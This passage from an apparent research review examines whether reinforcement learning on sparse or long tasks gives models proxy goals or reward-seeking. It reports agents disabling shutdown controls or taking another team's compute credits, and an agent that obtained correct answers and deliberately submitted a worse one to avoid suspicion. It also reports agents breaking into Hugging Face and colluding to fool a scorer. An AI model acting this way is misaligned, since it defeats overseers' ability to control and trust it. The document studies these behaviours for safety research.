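The researchers trained small language models from scratch on nine million games by a scripted player, so they knew exactly how often each model had seen the switch. They then trained the models with GRPO, rewarding them only for leaving the room in time.

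When the switch was common enough in the original games, this training improved the models' judgment. The hammer's share of the model's preference fell from 22% to 10% after one failure and rose from 56% to 77% after two failures. The models learned to use the key as a means and to abandon it when the evidence suggested it would not work, so outcome reward does not necessarily turn a frequently useful tool into a goal.

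When the switch was rare, most runs failed to learn it. The key usually worked, so reward kept strengthening its use. When the switch was rarest, training cut the small probability the model had given to the hammer by a quarter to a half.

The experiment used nine rules, each with its own obstacle and usual tool. In 138 of 210 training runs, the model didn't learn to switch tools on any of the rules. In 53 it learned to switch on all nine, and in only 19 did it learn to switch on some but not others. In one successful run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during training, yet it became 93 percentage points more likely to switch to it. It had apparently learned to try the other tool whenever the usual one failed.

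Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict which runs would learn this rule by counting groups of attempts. Suppose a single attempt at a problem has a probability q of switching at the right time and winning. A group of N attempts then includes at least one such win with probability

1 − (1 − q)^N

Adding this up over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups. One run in ten learned to switch when that number was about 10, half did when it was about 35, and nine in ten did when it was about 80.

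The number of groups mattered more than the number of attempts. With 102,400 attempts divided into groups of 4 or 16, nine out of ten runs learned the rule, but with groups of 256, only one did. Groups of 256 allowed only 400 problems, about 20 of which would have had a changed lock, so at most about 20 groups could be expected to include a win with the hammer. When the researchers showed the same 400 problems eight times, all ten runs learned to switch.

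More training also helped. No run learned a switch that made up one in 232 of the relevant decisions in the original games. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it, almost exactly as predicted from the count.

The figure of 35 is specific to this game and training method. A lower learning rate, for example, required two to three times as many successful groups. The models were also tiny, with at most 85 million parameters, and all the rules had the same structure, which may be why the models learned them together.

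Suppose the same figure of 35 applied to the task in which an agent has a 90% chance of passing each stage, and that a new way of working appears in 1% of attempts, whether or not they succeed. With eight attempts per group, a run would need about 1,300 groups to expect 35 successful attempts that use the new way of working if the task had ten stages, and about 85,000 if it had fifty. Long tasks with rare success could therefore leave a model relying on whatever it already did often.

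When success is rare, training may still strengthen an intermediate goal that the model already tends to pursue, such as gathering resources, because the few successes may include enough examples of it. A model that almost never gathers resources may not learn to, even when doing so would help. The experiment supports this argument about sparse outcomes but not a claim about delay, since each game allowed only four to seven moves.

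### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that values finishing tasks for its own sake behaves much like one that finishes them because it expects a reward from the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, July 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what a model believes about the grader.

The researchers write fictional documents about what a grader and OpenAI's leadership want. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while the leadership values honesty. In the other set, these preferences are swapped. They train one copy of a model on each set and then give both copies the same task. If the difference in the copies' behaviour matches the difference in what the grader supposedly rewards, the grader has more influence on the model than the leadership does. They avoid putting this information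 in the prompt, because the model might disbelieve it or recognise a test.

They used the method on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed only to improve capabilities, without safety training. In one test, the model must either keep a promise to be honest with a supervisor or break it to complete the task. The table shows how often each version broke the promise, over about 300 attempts.

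| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards completion | Believes grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before training on any documents, the late version broke the promise about as often as the copy in the first column. If it had valued completing tasks for its own sake, learning that the grader preferred honesty should have changed its behavior much less. Its behavior before that training could have looked like a strong goal of this kind. The design resembles a devaluation test, but it changes what the model expects to be rewarded for rather than what the reward is worth.

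Two other explanations are less convincing. The first is that the documents made honesty more prominent in general. Both sets did make the early version break fewer promises, but this would affect both copies, so it cannot easily explain the difference between them. The second is that the late version was better at acting on any belief it learned from documents. The researchers tested this with harmless coding-style preferences, such as which quotation marks to use. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly followed the grader over users or developers as training went on. When the documents set two other parties against each other, the effect changed comparatively little.

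The researchers also studied a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that someone else had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the one trained to cheat. This supports the idea that rewarding exploits can teach a model to follow graders' preferences in general, not just to use particular tricks.

These results suggest that reward-seeking explains the behaviour of the late version of o3 better than task-specific intermediate goals do, at least in tasks like these. A model that can work out what a grader will reward may have less need for a nearer proxy, because it can plan intermediate steps as needed. If so, Hubinger and colleagues' argument from computation would apply less strongly to such a model than to a simpler agent.

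However, the test does not show whether a model seeks reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its goals. The researchers also treat reward-seeking as context-dependent, so the same model could seek reward on coding tasks and follow simpler habits in conversation. The late version had received more training, but not necessarily on longer tasks, so its behaviour does not show that delayed reward causes reward-seeking.

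### Self-preservation and resources

Ngo and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning on many tasks could lead models to increasingly pursue goals that are useful for nearly all of those tasks, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for such an increase in OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released versions from throughout its training. They gave 16 versions the same 76 prompts about situations such as an impending shutdown or a chance to hide unwanted behaviour. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response expressed the relevant intermediate goal.

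| Stage of training | Share of responses with an instrumental goal | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After training on preferred answers | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5–20% |

The share rose and then fell, but much of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. The further increase by step 200 is small compared with the uncertainty. The later fall is clearer. The share also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% at the start to 22.4% at the end.

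The measure is rough. A second judge agreed with GPT-4o on about 69% of responses on average, but only 55% at the peak. The researchers also note that a lower score could mean the model became less likely to express such reasoning, without any change in its underlying goals. Even so, the results count against a simple claim that more reinforcement learning makes models pursue power.

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) provides slight evidence the other way. It compares versions of Qwen3 tuned to follow instructions with versions that reason at length before answering. For the 4B model, 9.86% of the reasoning version's responses contained instrumental goals, compared with 4.23% for the instruction-tuned version. For the 30B model, the figures were 4.23% and 2.82%. These differences are small, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement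 learning.

Prompts had a far larger effect. Replacing a sentence that discouraged such goals with one that encouraged them raised the rate by about 68 percentage points for the 4B instruction-following model and 79 for the 30B one. A high score on such tests may therefore reflect the prompt more than the effects of training.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to reduce this problem by observing agents' actions in ordinary-looking computer work. In one of their seven tasks, an agent has to save a machine-learning run before a cost-control system shuts it down. It can use an approved export tool or request an extension, but it can also disable the shutdown controls. In another task, the agent has an incentive to take another team's cloud-computing credits without approval.

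Ten models took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 attempts, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of the cases. Blocking the permitted route raised the rate most, by 15.7 percentage points, or 33 cases in 210 attempts. Telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect.

This pattern suggests that the agents mostly used the shortcuts as a means to an end. If the agents had valued extra credits or continued operation for their own sake, they would likely have pursued them more often when the permitted route was open. However, the study was not designed to compare models with more and less reinforcement learning, and its tasks were short.

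The tests provide no consistent evidence that current reinforcement learning makes models seek resources or self-preservation. Alparslan and colleagues point out that a reward for correct mathematics or code provides little direct incentive to acquire resources or avoid shutdown, which may explain this result. A model trained for weeks on projects where extra computing power helped might behave differently.

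### Incidents with frontier agents

Incidents outside controlled experiments also provide evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working on a cybersecurity benchmark. According to The Decoder, OpenAI initially said the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research then investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents found a general way to cheat on the benchmark within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept their cheats. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the agents' motive was to understand how the scorer worked.

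The behaviour fits reward-seeking, since the agents put so much effort into the scoring process. But a benchmark score does not normally change a model's weights, so the agents may have sought a high score where it could bring them no reward, which would resemble collecting surplus keys. Alternatively, they might not have known that the score would bring no reward, or might have assumed that their users wanted a high score.

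The evidence is weaker than the number of agents suggests, because their choices were not independent. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 unauthorised messages, and an agent that read about a cheat in one of them might have copied it without having looked for one itself. METR also found that 7% of the transcripts it examined had been spoofed.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports similar behaviour in other models. It describes early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculating about what a grader would check. It also says that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

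Such reports show that agents sometimes reason about graders and act on that reasoning, but they do not explain how the agents came to do so. They do not compare agents that differ only in the length of their training tasks or in how often those tasks brought reward. METR has called for investigations into the motives behind such incidents and how training and deployment produced them. Without that information, an incident could be explained by a general pursuit of reward, a habit from earlier training on faulty tests, or an attempt to complete the task by any available means.

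### Longer episodes and earlier feedback

In 2023, Carlsmith examined another way long tasks might shape a model's goals. Within an episode, training penalises a model for ignoring later consequences that affect its reward. A model trained on hour-long episodes has no direct incentive to care about the following day, but one trained on month-long episodes has to attend to effects that arrive weeks later. A model that has learned to care about consequences a month away might also care about what happens after the episode ends.

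In Carlsmith's earlier argument about slow feedback, a late outcome leads the learner to pursue something nearer, whereas here it leads the learner to look further ahead. Both could happen in the same model. For example, an agent might value building up savings as a nearer proxy for completing a project, and continue to save after the project is over.

The argument is plausible for a model that plans, but less so for one that relies on habits. GRPO strengthens the first step of a successful month-long attempt whether or not the model was planning for the end of the month when it took that step. A model could learn to keep careful notes because successful attempts contain them, without representing the consequences that make notes useful. Training on long episodes favors foresight only to the extent that it earns more reward than simpler routines.

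Longer training episodes can also correct an intermediate goal, as long as training includes situations where the goal is no longer useful and the reward depends on what the agent does in them. In the shield experiment, only the agent with the shortest training episodes kept seeking shields after they had stopped being useful.

Another argument is that late outcomes play a smaller role. A language model begins reinforcement learning after training on huge amounts of text by people who pursue goals, plan and use tools, so it does not have to learn from a late reward to look for evidence or make a backup. Developers can also add feedback on individual turns. If the text and the feedback are rich enough, the final outcome may mainly select among ways of working that the model already has.

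The puzzle game supports part of this view. When the switch was rare in the original games, the models usually didn't learn it from reward. Kobayashi and colleagues' networks likewise learned subgoals by imitation before they earned any reward. But with enough successful groups, outcome reward did change how the puzzle models used their tools, and the agent in Kobayashi and colleagues' experiment learned from it to combine its subgoals. Later versions of o3 were also much more sensitive to their beliefs about the grader than earlier ones, although all had started from a pretrained model.

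Early feedback does not necessarily prevent proxy goals. An agent can acquire a tendency to collect keys or resources in pretraining, and rewards for individual turns can encourage it to search when it should answer. The wait for the final reward is less likely to have created a goal that has one of these sources, but the goal could still lead the agent away from the intended outcome.

Developers could train an agent to care about distant results even with short episodes and quick rewards. They might reward each step according to how useful people expect it to be years later, as the company in Mallen and Shlegeris's example does when it rewards an AI for apparent research progress. The length of the agent's training tasks would then be a poor guide to how far ahead it looks.
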